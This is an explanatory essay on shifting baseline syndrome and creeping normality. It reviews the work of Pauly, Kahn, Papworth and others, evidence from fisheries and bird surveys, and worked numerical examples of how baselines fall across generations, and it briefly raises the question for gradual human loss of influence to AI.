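# Shifting baselines and creeping normality: can a society decline without noticing?

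## What shifting baselines and creeping normality mean

Shifting baseline syndrome is a change in what people accept as normal, caused by lost knowledge of earlier conditions. A baseline is the past or expected state that a person or institution uses to judge whether something has changed. People who know only the conditions of their own lifetime tend to use those as the baseline, so they do not count whatever disappeared before their time as a loss. Creeping normality is a related process in which people accept a large change because it happens in steps too small to provoke objection.

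Ecologists apply the idea of shifting baselines mostly to fish stocks, wildlife and forests, but others have used it much more widely. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), the environmental writer George Monbiot applied it to politics, arguing that people put up with despotism because they normalise whatever surrounds them. He offered this as an analogy, without evidence. The question arises for AI because some writers, including the researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, expect people to slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. If that happens, there might be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

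### Two origins in the same year

For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), the psychologist Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 children from a poor community in Houston. The children were in the first, third and fifth grades, roughly six to eleven years old, and most thought it morally wrong to pollute a waterway. Kahn recounts in *Environmental Amnesia* that two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain both well, but only one-third thought Houston had either. Oil refineries gave the city a distinct smell on many days. Kahn's explanation is that children need experience of something cleaner to recognize dirty air, and these children had little.

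Kahn later called this environmental generational amnesia. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, Kahn (2026) gives the current definition, which is that each generation builds its idea of a normal natural world from the environment of its own childhood, so the idea gets poorer as the environment does. The Houston interviews are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Kahn and Friedman interviewed one age group at one time and did not ask parents or grandparents the same questions. An eight-year-old may also fail to connect the word "pollution" with the smell outside for reasons unrelated to a baseline. The idea may still be right, but a single round of interviews with children could not show a norm shifting from one generation to the next.

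Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, wrote the one-page essay "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries" for the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*. He told Oceana that an editor had a page to fill after another contributor failed to deliver, and that he quickly wrote down what was on his mind. By March 2023, other works had cited the essay 1,560 times, according to *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023).

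Pauly was writing about fisheries scientists, who take the size of the stocks and the mix of species at the start of their careers as their reference point. The stocks fall over a career, and the next cohort takes the smaller stocks as its own reference point. Each cohort may accurately measure the decline during its own career, but nobody adds up the losses across careers, so managers set lower recovery targets as the stocks shrink. The "anecdotes" of the title are old reports of bigger fish and fuller nets, which could correct the error if scientists were willing to use them. Pauly complained to Oceana that astronomers will accept a Sumerian record of an eclipse, while fisheries scientists dismiss a record of a fish larger than today's.

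H. C. Dannevig, an Australian superintendent of fisheries investigations, had seen the pattern long before. In 1903 Dannevig reported on a survey that had asked fishers whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Alleway and colleagues quote Dannevig's remark on how evenly opinion changed "from the younger to the older". Dannevig took this change with age as a sign that the cod were declining. A modern reader is more likely to conclude that the younger fishers had no way of knowing whether the supply had fallen.

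Kahn and Pauly disagree about how hard it is to correct a shifted baseline. Kahn (2026) argues in *Reflections on* that Pauly's version assumes people can correct their baselines with historical records and current knowledge, whereas a norm formed in early childhood is much harder to shift. Kahn had made the same point in an interview with Venkatesh, *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, saying that people who learn about an environmental problem still measure it against what was normal when they were small. If Pauly is right, showing adults a good record of the past should change what they think a healthy river or sea looks like. Kahn's view predicts that they will believe the record but still feel that the river of their childhood was the proper one. Kahn describes the research on generational amnesia so far as modest in size but consistent.

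### Where the terms begin and end

Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* gives a widely used definition of the syndrome as a gradual change in the accepted norm for the state of nature, which happens because people lack experience, memory or knowledge of its past state. Defined this way, the syndrome concerns people's perceptions. A decline in fish is a condition for it but not a cause, since people can watch a stock collapse and still remember exactly how it used to be. Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, objects that authors frequently mislabel the syndrome "shifting baselines", a term that refers only to changing biological conditions and leaves out the social and psychological side.

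The change can also be for the better. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* counts misjudged improvement as part of the syndrome, and some ecologists speak of "lifting baselines". Alleway and colleagues mention recovering species that people take to be invasive or overabundant because nobody alive is used to seeing so many of them.

Choosing a baseline also requires judgement, because records alone cannot show which date to use. Alleway and colleagues point out that the chosen date determines when change starts to count, and that whatever came before can be ignored. Pauly used 1950 as the starting year for a reconstruction of world fish catches, and told Oceana that any such choice is ultimately arbitrary. For restoring the sea, Pauly would use the 1880s, when the first trawlers worked off England. Monbiot wanted to go back further, to the abundance that the first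 Europeans found on the North American coast. Early baselines can mislead too. Alleway and colleagues add that colonisers used the picture of a "pristine" past, empty of people, to justify taking land from those who had managed it for millennia. To assess a claim that a society has failed to notice a decline, readers therefore need to know which starting point it uses and why.

Creeping normality can affect people who live through the whole change, so it does not depend on one generation replacing another. The usual account comes from the geographer Jared Diamond, who credits the term to politicians. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond writes that when a situation worsens slowly, each year is only slightly worse than the one before, and ordinary ups and downs hide the difference. People's standard of what is normal shifts with the conditions, and decades may pass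 before somebody realises how much better things used to be. The same people would have objected if the whole change had come in a single year.

### Papworth's table

If old people report a decline and young people do not, the young may never have learned what was lost, or the old may be romanticising their youth. Jones restates a scheme that Sarah Papworth and colleagues published in 2009 for telling such cases apart. It classifies them by whether the environment really changed and whether people's perceptions of change differ with age or experience.

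| | Perceptions differ by age | Perceptions do not differ by age |
|---|---|---|
| **The environment changed** | Generational amnesia | Personal amnesia, or change blindness |
| **The environment did not change** | Memory illusion | Accurate static perception |

An invented fishing village makes the cells easier to distinguish. The harbour office has kept a ledger of the average daily catch for fifty years. One fisher is 70 and started at 20, and another is 25 and started five years ago. An interviewer asks both what the boats bring in now and what they brought in when each fisher started.

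*Generational amnesia* is the loss of knowledge of past conditions because older people's experience does not reach younger people. The ledger shows that the catch fell from 100 baskets a day to 40, a little under 2 per cent a year. Both fishers know today's figure, but the old one remembers 100 and describes a collapse, while the young one started at about 44 and says the catch has hardly changed. Neither has forgotten anything, but the young fisher never learned about the earlier catches from the old one.

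*Personal amnesia* occurs when people believe that present conditions also held in the past, even though they lived through different ones. Suppose the ledger is the same, but now the old fisher also says that the catch has always been about 40. Both fishers are right about the present, but the old one has forgotten fifty years of change that he or she witnessed.

In psychology, *change blindness* ordinarily means any failure to notice a change. In Papworth's scheme, it means only that people report past conditions as if they still held. If the ledger shows the same decline, both fishers give the past catch of 100 baskets as the current one, the old fisher from memory and the young one from the village's reputation.

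*Memory illusion* means remembering a change that did not happen, or one that does not match independent records. This time the ledger shows 40 baskets in each of the fifty years. The young fisher says 40, but the old one remembers 100 and regrets a decline that never happened. An old fisher can also make the opposite error and remember past catches as smaller than they were.

In the remaining case, *accurate static perception*, nothing has changed and nobody thinks it has. The ledger shows 40 throughout, and both fishers say 40.

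Interviews alone can't distinguish the village with generational amnesia from the one with memory illusion, because in both the old fisher reports a fall from 100 to 40 and the young one says that little has changed. Nor can they distinguish personal amnesia from accurate static perception, because in both villages everyone says that it was always 40. Only the ledger shows which village in each pair is which. This is a problem for the field because the most common evidence for the syndrome is a gap between old and young. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a review of many such surveys, acknowledges that memory illusion could bias the age differences it found.

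Agreement between young and old tells a researcher less than the table might suggest. Both fishers could correctly describe the fall from 100 to 40, in which case neither has misperceived the decline. Or the whole village could believe in a golden age that the ledger does not support. So the researcher has to check shared accounts against the record too.

Papworth and colleagues therefore set two conditions for identifying shifting baseline syndrome. First, the environment must have changed enough for people to perceive it. Second, a comparison of people's perceptions with independent data on that change must show either generational or personal amnesia. For generational amnesia, everyone must describe the present correctly, but their view of the change must depend on their age or experience. For personal amnesia, people of all ages must see no difference between past and present.

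The Houston interviews do not meet these conditions, because they lack an older group and a record of the city's earlier air. Neither does the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, which Soga and Gaston present as a good example of the syndrome's effects. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, a British conservation body drew up restoration objectives for the bank in 2012 from the previous ten years of data, although historical records show vast changes there since the early nineteenth century. The baseline was certainly recent, but the officials may have known about the older losses and used the figures they had. Jones found only three earlier studies of the syndrome among environmental managers, including the one behind this example, and none of them compared people's perceptions with biological data.

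Researchers disagree about how much evidence there is, probably in part because they differ over what counts. Soga and Gaston say evidence is accumulating rapidly, while Jones, who holds studies to Papworth's conditions, finds very little. Researchers also use the terms for the two amnesias loosely. The paper on lynx and wolves applies "personal amnesia" to any mismatch between an individual's perception and the actual change. That definition would include memory illusion, an error that Papworth's scheme was meant to exclude.

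### Three meanings of "unnoticed"

People who say that a decline went unnoticed may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

They may mean that nobody perceived the change. Sometimes the change is out of sight. Diamond's example is the soil of Australia and the Pacific island of Mangareva, where the first farmers saw lush vegetation and could not have known that the plants held most of the nutrients and the soil hardly any. Sometimes the change is visible in principle but hidden by ordinary variation. If good and bad seasons move the village's catch up or down by a fifth, a yearly decline of under 2 per cent will not show in any one season, and a fisher would need many years of figures to find it.

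They may instead mean that people saw the present state accurately and took it as normal. In north-central Arizona, a century of keeping fire out had made the ponderosa pine forests much denser. A survey that Soga and Gaston describe found that rural residents, who live closest to the trees, were less willing than others to accept thinning and controlled burning. The researchers inferred that these residents were used to dense forest and had trouble seeing a thinned one as healthy. That is plausible, though people who live next to a forest might also object to smoke. If Kahn is right, people can keep a norm of this kind even when they know the facts. The young fisher could believe every figure in the ledger and still think a catch ought to be 40 baskets.

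Or they may mean that people recognised the decline and did nothing about it. Diamond treats this as a separate stage of failure, and perhaps the most common one. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers and ponds because no state law required them to clean up. After the law changed, some extracted the ore and declared bankruptcy before they had to pay for the cleanup. The companies knew what they were doing, and they stood to make large, certain and immediate profits, while the losses were spread across so many people that each had little reason to fight.

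Papworth and colleagues reasonably ask how people could be expected to work against a change they are unaware of, but people who fail to act may still have been aware of the change. To find out which failure occurred in the village, an interviewer would have to ask the fishers what the catch used to be, then what a good catch should be, and then whether those who answered correctly had ever tried to fish less.

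## How a baseline falls as generations replace each other: the evidence from fisheries

In Pauly's account, each generation of fishers or scientists measures losses against the stock it saw at the start of its career. The baseline falls when the oldest generation retires, because nobody still working has seen the larger stock. Managers who rely on the memories of those still working can set a lower target than their predecessors did, even if they are just as ambitious.

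### A worked example

Suppose that a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 2 per cent a year for 100 years. Each year leaves 98 per cent of the previous year's fish, so the share remaining at the end is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. That is 133 tonnes. How large the loss looks depends on where a person starts counting:

| Baseline | Stock at that time | Loss by year 100 | Half of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
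| Year 0 | 1,000 tonnes | 87% | 500 tonnes |
| Start of a 40-year career | 298 tonnes | 55% | 149 tonnes |
| Start of a 20-year career | 199 tonnes | 33% | 99 tonnes |

If the stock falls by a fraction r each year, the total loss after T years is 1-(1-r)^T. A person who remembers only the last w years has seen a loss of 1-(1-r)^w.

The second formula does not contain T, so the loss a person sees does not depend on how long the decline has lasted. A fisher with 40 years of memory sees a 55 per cent loss both in year 50, when the full loss is 64 per cent, and in year 200, when it is 98 per cent. Every cohort reports a decline of the same size and cannot tell from its own experience how many earlier cohorts could have reported one too.

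The last column of the table shows how this could affect a target. Suppose managers must keep the stock above half of its baseline, and they take the baseline from the most senior fisher's memory. While the fisher with 40 years of memory is working, the threshold is 149 tonnes. The stock is 133 tonnes, so the managers have to restrict fishing. When that fisher retires, the most senior one left has 20 years of memory, and the threshold drops to 99 tonnes. The stock is now above the threshold, although it has not grown.

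Fishers would know about more of the decline if each generation told the next how large the stock used to be. Suppose the fisher with 20 years of memory had learned this on the first day of work from someone retiring after 40 years. The younger fisher's knowledge would then cover 60 years and a loss of 70 per cent. If the retiring fisher had also been told on the first day of work, by someone else leaving after 40 years, it would cover the whole century and the full 87 per cent. Two conversations would be enough, provided that the listeners believed and remembered what they heard. Something like this seems to have happened on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire, where fishing communities passed down stories of plentiful catches and the fishers' baselines did not shift.

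The example also assumes that people's baselines date from their first year at work. For *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, McClenachan and Neal (2023) asked 23 lobster fishers in Maine when the Gulf of Maine had been "natural". The median date was 11 years before the person started fishing. About a third chose a date in the decade when they started, and 43 per cent chose one to three decades earlier. These baselines go back a little further than Pauly's version implies, perhaps because the fishers had listened to older relatives and colleagues. An extra 11 years would raise the loss known to the fisher with 20 years of memory from 33 to 47 per cent, still far below 87 per cent. The sample is very small, though, and fishers' experience correlates with the date they chose only when one person, who answered 1500, is excluded.

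### What older and younger fishers report

In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published a survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. They asked the fishers to name species and fishing sites that had been depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, even though people who remembered that abundance were still alive.

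Soga and Gaston estimate that fishery resources in the upper part of the gulf declined by 60 per cent or more over 50 years. A steady decline of 60 per cent over that period is about 1.8 per cent a year, so the 2 per cent a year in the worked example is not extreme.

Papworth and colleagues objected that a difference in remembered catches shows only that the generations had different experiences. A fisher who once landed 25 groupers in a day and another who has never landed more than one could still agree about how common groupers used to be. Researchers therefore have to ask fishers what they think the sea itself used to be like. Some of the fisheries studies also lacked the independent data that Papworth's conditions require.

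Comparing best catches also has a statistical problem. The best day in a 40-year career will usually beat the best day in a five-year career even if the sea has not changed, because the older fisher has had many more days on which to get lucky. The lists of depleted species and sites are better evidence because they at least record fishers' opinions about the sea. But older fishers have also had more time to learn the names of species and visit more sites, which could make their lists longer.

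Ainsworth, Pitcher and Rotinsulu (2008), in *Evidence of Fishery Depletions and Shifting Cognitive Baselines in Eastern Indonesia*, dealt with half of the objection. They used interviews with fishers in the Raja Ampat archipelago about how abundant marine species had been, and older fishers recalled greater abundance than younger ones. The researchers combined the interviews with other indicators of depletion to estimate abundance in each decade from 1970 onwards, using a fuzzy expert system, which is a set of rules for converting loose verbal judgements into numbers. They set the estimate's absolute scale from government figures on catch per unit of fishing effort in recent years. By this estimate, some species may have declined tenfold.

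The Indonesian interviews asked about the sea, not just the fishers' own best days. But the estimate of the decline came largely from the same interviews, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. If the older fishers had exaggerated, the estimate would be too large. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, a study that used a similar method, found that older fishers saw a greater relative decrease since 1970 than younger ones did. Asking about a fixed year is better than asking people how things were when they started, because everyone then judges the same period.

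Surveys elsewhere have found the same pattern. *Shifting baselines in fishers' perceptions of island reef fishery degradation* (Bunce, Rodwell and colleagues, 2008) reports that on the island of Rodrigues in the Indian Ocean, the oldest of three generations of fishers named more depleted species. Soga and Gaston describe a similar difference in Tanga, Tanzania, where younger fishers were less likely to think that catches had shrunk or that stocks were overfished. It would be surprising if age gaps in so many places were all due to old people romanticising their youth, but more surveys of this kind cannot rule that out, because that tendency could be just as widespread.

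### Checking memories against other records

Photographs can show a decline without relying on memory. In Key West, Florida, charter boats hang the largest fish of the day on a board at the dock, and a professional photographer took pictures of these boards between 1956 and 1985. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, compared them with photographs taken at the same docks in 2007. The boards had stayed the same size, so McClenachan used them for scale to measure 1,275 fish. The average weight fell from 19.9 kg in 1956–1960 to 2.3 kg in 2007, a drop of 88 per cent.

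The main change was in which kinds of fish people caught; most kinds had not become smaller, although sharks had. Large groupers made up 66 per cent of the weight on the boards in the late 1950s, whereas 72 per cent of the fish in 2007 were snappers, mostly little more than 30 cm long. Regulation caused some of this change, because the authorities had banned catching two large grouper species in the 1990s. But the decline remained significant when McClenachan excluded the protected species.

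Adjusted for inflation, the price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day throughout the period, and the number of passengers per trip showed no significant trend between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among recreational fishers. That may be right, but the photographs, though good evidence of the decline, are very weak evidence of what anyone thought of it. Nobody asked the passengers, who may have known that people used to catch much bigger fish and still thought a day on the water was worth $45.

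The photographs also start late, in 1956. Commercial boats had been fishing for large groupers since at least the 1880s and had fished for sharks in the 1930s and 1940s, so someone who took the 1956 photographs as a baseline would still underestimate the loss.

Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014), in *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, come much closer to meeting Papworth's objection. They interviewed 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, and also used 16 years of landing records for bluefish and underwater counts of groupers and parrotfish from 1992 to 2012. The landings and counts both declined. Divers had not recorded the large parrotfish *Scarus trispinosus* on any count since 1995.

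The researchers asked each fisher which species people were overexploiting. Among line fishers, those with less than 16 years of experience named 2 species on average, while those with more than 30 years named 10.5. These answers reflect the fishers' perceptions, but independent data confirm that several important species in the area had declined.

The results for spearfishers suggest some caution about the size of the gap. Those with less than 8 years of practice named an average of 1.4 overexploited species, and those with 8 to 15 years named 5.8. A few years seems a short time for a baseline to shift that much. Beginners probably named fewer species partly because they had not yet learned much about the local fish, which would be true even if the stocks were healthy.

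Macedo, Ziveri and colleagues interviewed 155 fishers and fishmongers on Maio, an island in Cabo Verde off West Africa, for *Local knowledge and official landing data point to decades of fishery stock decline* (2025). They compared the interviews with official landing records from 1995 to 2019. In the records, the catch of groupers per trip fell while the catch of jacks and related fish rose. The interviewees' median best catch was 200 kg for those aged 50 or over, 75 kg for those aged 30 to 49 and 52 kg for those under 30. Of those under 30, 23.5 per cent said that fish had not been declining, compared with 1.7 per cent of those aged 50 or over.

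Macedo and colleagues treat that last difference as evidence of the syndrome. The evidence is thin because the young group had only 21 members, and 23.5 per cent of them is four or five people. A yes-or-no question is also a poor test of cohort replacement. In the worked example, somebody with ten years of experience has seen an 18 per cent loss and could correctly say that the stock is falling. Pauly's mechanism predicts that young people will underestimate the decline, even if most of them acknowledge it.

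Asked when the decline began, more than half of the young and middle groups said five to ten years ago, while the most common answer among the old was up to 15 years ago. In the north of the island, a larger share of the old group said up to 30 years ago. People therefore tended to date the decline by how far back their own experience went, although even many of the old gave quite recent dates.

The Maio records have gaps too. They come from one beach in the south, while much of the grouper fishing was in the north, and they begin decades after the oldest fishers started fishing. For one group of large groupers, officials recorded catches only in 1995, which suggests the fish were already in decline when monitoring began. Macedo and colleagues acknowledge that their catch indicators do not necessarily prove shifting baseline syndrome.

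In *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona*, Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues (2025) concluded that the syndrome was not present. They asked fishers how the abundance of six commercially important species had changed, then compared the replies with scientific stock assessments, using biological data that did not come from the fishery. The two did not differ significantly. The researchers found some variation in how fishers perceived the changes, which they thought might cause problems later.

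This result is important because it meets both parts of Papworth's objection and shows that a shift isn't inevitable when one generation replaces another. But the comparison goes back only as far as the assessments. If people had removed most of the fish before scientists began counting, fishers and scientists could agree about every recent change and still share a baseline that was far too low. The result also doesn't hold for the whole Mediterranean. *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* (2021) reports perceived declines in sole, cuttlefish and mantis shrimp, and evidence of the syndrome among novices.

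When a loss predates every living fisher's career, older and younger fishers may not differ in their beliefs about it. McClenachan and Neal found a difference among the Maine lobster fishers for cod, which crashed in the early 1990s. Those who thought a natural Gulf of Maine had more cod than today had started fishing in 1982 on average, compared with 2004 for those who thought it had the same amount. One who started in 2013 had never seen a cod. Halibut were abundant in the nineteenth century, too long ago for any living fisher to remember. Only 42 per cent of the fishers believed there had once been more halibut, and this belief did not vary with experience. Surveys that look for disagreement between young and old will therefore tend to miss the oldest losses, where the baseline may have shifted furthest.

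As new fishers replace older ones, an increase can go unnoticed as easily as a decline. Baselines rose in Maine, where the lobster population has grown about fivefold since the 1980s, partly because there are fewer cod and other predators. Most fishers knew that lobsters used to be scarcer, but the few who thought today's numbers were natural had started fishing in 2008 on average.

### How a lowered baseline could reach policy

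Soga and Gaston describe a feedback loop in which people who do not know how much has been lost are more tolerant of further losses and less inclined to prevent them. The environment then gets worse, and the next generation starts from a lower point. This ignorance can also lead policymakers to choose weak targets, as may have happened with the Dogger Bank objectives, which were based on ten years of data.

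The loop is plausible, but most of the evidence concerns only its first step. Pauly wrote about fisheries scientists, who advise on targets, but the surveys mostly cover fishers, who usually do not. Researchers have hardly examined the baselines of the people who make the decisions, apart from a few studies such as Jones's test on conservation managers.

McClenachan and Neal provide some evidence that what people remember affects what they want. They asked the Maine fishers how abundant six kinds of animal had naturally been and how abundant they should be in future. For cod, herring, halibut and whales, the two answers did not differ significantly, though a sample of only 23 people cannot show that they were the same. The answers for lobsters clearly differed. Although 91 per cent of the fishers thought that there had been fewer lobsters in the past, 87 per cent wanted today's numbers to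 continue, and none wanted fewer. The fishers make their living from lobsters, so a natural baseline was not their only standard.

McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues tried to put a price on the effect in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (2018). They surveyed 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, online about how local coral reefs had changed over the past ten years. Respondents also chose between possible futures for the sea. Some included protected areas, with better fishing, more coral or less coastal development, at a monthly cost to the respondent. One had no protected area and no cost, but the reefs got worse. The researchers varied the costs and benefits to estimate how much people would pay for protection.

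Respondents who perceived a decline in reef health were willing to pay $256.80 a year for a hypothetical protected area, compared with $102.50 for the rest. The researchers suggest that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, may explain part of the difference. People see protection as recovering a loss, rather than just as an improvement, only if they know that the reef used to be richer.

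The difference is large, but it does not show that a lowered baseline makes people less willing to pay. People who already care about reefs may be more likely both to notice a decline and to offer money. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a random half of the respondents a record of the reef's past before asking everyone to choose. The payments were also hypothetical. The survey covered only ten years and did not compare generations, so it measured something closer to a failure to notice recent change than to the loss of an older generation's knowledge.

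Even an accurate memory may not produce much support for recovery. Most of the Maine fishers remembered or knew about abundant cod and wanted the fish back. But large companies had acquired many of the fishing permits, and the fishers doubted they would be allowed to catch the cod if it recovered. Some also worried that more cod would mean fewer lobsters.

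## Forgetting between generations and within a lifetime: what surveys show

Most of the fisheries surveys compared old and young respondents. This can reveal generational amnesia, but it misses personal amnesia, which affects all ages alike. Papworth and colleagues looked for both in the 2009 paper that set out the distinction.

### Hunters in central Africa and villagers in Yorkshire

Papworth and colleagues asked 17 hunters in Gabon and 47 in Equatorial Guinea about changes in the animals they hunted. They also asked 50 residents of a Yorkshire village which birds were most common now and in the past, and compared the answers with bird counts.

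The hunters' answers were largely inconclusive. Jones regards only the British case as conclusive, and the African samples were small. Splitting 17 hunters into young and old leaves eight or nine in each group, so one or two people with unusual memories could create a difference or hide one.

In the village, older residents were more accurate than younger ones about the past, but not about the present. Papworth's conditions for generational amnesia require this pattern. The question about the present also works as a control, because if older residents had simply known more about birds, they should have done better on both.

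The evidence for personal amnesia is that 36 per cent of the villagers, or 18 people, named the same birds for both periods. Some of them had probably forgotten what the birds used to be like. But someone who paid no attention to birds in the past might give the same answer, because today's birds are the obvious guess, so the answers alone don't show who had forgotten.

Another weakness, Jones notes, is that the bird counts covered a short period and a small area, which made real differences harder to detect and limited the number of explanations the researchers could test.

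### Ten garden birds in England

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison with more people and a much longer record. Its online questionnaire drew 330 people in south-east England and covered ten species, most of them common garden birds. The species had fared very differently in England, where tree pipits had declined by 86 per cent since 1967 and collared doves had roughly quadrupled since 1972.

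Participants ranked the species they recognised from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they were 18. The researchers ranked the same species using counts from the participant's county, which went back to 1966. They compared the participants' rankings with the count-based ones using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

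Age made no significant difference to how well people ranked today's birds, but older people's rankings of past birds agreed better with the counts. The correlation rose by 0.007 for each year of age, so a 60-year-old's would on average be about 0.28 higher than a 20-year-old's. The older person also had the harder task of remembering much further back.

Jones and colleagues conclude that this is generational amnesia, and the result does fit Papworth's conditions, but it differs from the process Pauly described. The survey asked people what birds were like when they were 18, which was 1971 for a 65-year-old and 2011 for a 25-year-old. It did not ask about birds before their own time, so it did not test whether young people knew about earlier losses. Younger adults knew less about a past they had lived through themselves, which could just mean that they had paid less attention to birds at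 18.

Rankings also cannot reveal an overall decline. If all ten species had halved, their order would have stayed the same, and someone who had noticed no change could still have ranked them perfectly. Respondents were also asked whether each species had increased, declined or stayed the same, which is a more direct test of the syndrome. Older people did no better on that question than younger people. People who could recognise more of the birds from photographs did best.

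To test for personal amnesia, the researchers looked at 199 people who had lived in the region both at 18 and when surveyed, and whose local birds had changed in between. Of these, 37 gave the same ranking for both periods. The researchers counted this as personal amnesia only if the ranking also matched current counts exactly, which left four people, or 2 per cent.

The true figure could well be higher, because a person who has forgotten the past can still put two of today's birds in the wrong order. The figure of 19 per cent for people who gave the same ranking twice is probably too high, since it will include some who guessed. All four clear cases were aged 40 or under, so the birds had relatively little time to change since these people were 18. People of all ages generally agreed better with the counts for the past than with those for the present. The opposite would have been more likely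 if they had tended to assume that the past was like the present.

The survey also asked how much conservation attention each species needed. Older people gave higher scores to house sparrows and tree pipits, which have both declined, and Jones and colleagues see this difference as a harmful effect of the syndrome. The abstract says the pattern held for three declining species, but the results show no effect of age for the third, the cuckoo. Older people also tended to give higher scores to blue tits and goldfinches, which have become more common. Older people may have been more inclined to want birds protected, whatever they knew about the trends.

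### Finland and the missing older people

Jones ran a similar questionnaire in Finland, expecting to find less of the syndrome because nature plays a large part in Finnish schooling and culture. The Finnish bird counts went back only to 1984, so Jones had to leave out everyone over 52. Among the remaining Finns, age had no significant effect on accuracy about the past. But when Jones limited the English sample to the same ages, the effect of age was no longer significant there either.

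Jones attributes this to range restriction, meaning that a relationship with age is harder to detect when a sample covers only part of the age range. The English figures support this explanation, since the estimated effect was still 0.007 per year of age but its standard error had grown from 0.002 to 0.005. The Finnish estimate was −0.011, so older Finns did slightly worse, if anything. Including people over 52 might have changed that, but there is no particular reason to expect so. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether Finns are less prone to the syndrome than the English.

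The problem affects other research as well. Jones calculated that a new study would need 12 people just to confirm that older people had lived through more change in bird numbers if it covered the full range of ages in England, and 22 if it covered the restricted range. (The thesis gives this increase as 45 per cent, but it is 83 per cent.) At least one other study of the syndrome excluded people over 60 because of concerns about their health, which left out the people whose baselines are most likely to differ from those of the young.

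### People who manage birds for a living

Pauly's original claim was about experts. Jones tested it on staff and volunteers who monitor or manage birds on English nature reserves. Of the 44 people who completed an interview, 36 made up 18 pairs, each with a more experienced and a less experienced person from the same reserve. On average, the more experienced had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier and the less experienced 7 years earlier.

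The interviews covered three species that had declined nationally (skylark, marsh tit and nightingale) and three that had increased (blackcap, nuthatch and buzzard). For each species, Jones asked how many breeding pairs the reserve had, how many it could have if it were managed entirely for that species, and how many it should aim for. If experienced managers had higher baselines for the declining birds, they should have given higher maximums and targets. Jones found no significant difference between the two groups for any species on any question.

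Jones argues that the differences between managers were so small that the syndrome would hardly matter among them even if a larger study detected it. Detecting a difference in targets would take 65 pairs of managers for blackcaps and 9,600 for skylarks, and Jones estimates that only about 250 pairs are available to interview. The argument is somewhat circular, because the estimates of the differences come from the same 18 pairs. In a sample that small, a moderate difference could easily look like none.

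Comparisons between colleagues are also hard to interpret, because two people on the same reserve talk to each other and read the same records. If they agree, the newer one may have learned about the past, or both may share a baseline that is too low. Jones compared the managers' answers with each other but not with old counts from the reserve. The question about the maximum was also not strictly about the past, since a manager could remember 40 pairs of nightingales and still doubt that the site could support them today.

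Still, other research on professionals points the same way. Jones cites interviews by Muldrow and colleagues with 54 experts on Florida's coral reefs, in which neither age nor experience affected the experts' baselines. Only 17 per cent said they relied on their own impressions over other data when making decisions. Professionals may be less prone to the syndrome because they can consult records, although that works only if somebody kept them. One of the reserve managers told Jones that "things that we think we will remember are never recorded".

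### Adding up the surveys

The studies of British birds involved only a few hundred people, many of whom already cared about wildlife. Soga and Gaston's broader review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, covers 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how perceptions differ with age or experience. For each measure, Soga and Gaston recorded whether older or younger people had the higher baseline, which often meant who thought the environment had changed more.

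| Subject of the studies | Measures | Older people higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **All** | **77** | **55** | **13** | **9** |

Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction. If age made no difference, the expected number would be 32, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Farmers, fishers and others in primary industries account for 60 of the 77 measures, but the pattern was just as strong among everyone else, with older people having the higher baseline in 12 of the 14 clear results.

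The review counts only the direction of each result. A study in which older people saw slightly more change, even if the difference was not statistically significant, counts as much as one in which they saw far more. Soga and Gaston had to work this way because the studies were too varied to combine their effects, and the sizes of those effects seem to differ a lot. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who thought water had become worse or scarcer was over 70 per cent lower in the younger generations than in the older. Other studies found almost no difference.

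Older people had the higher baseline in 24 of the 31 clear results on climate, but those 24 make up 57 per cent of all 42 climate results, including the unclear ones.

A more basic problem, which Papworth and colleagues raised about the fishers, is that old and young people may report different amounts of change simply because they have lived through different amounts. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that asking people how much change they perceive is a less direct measure than asking what they consider normal or healthy, but they count both.

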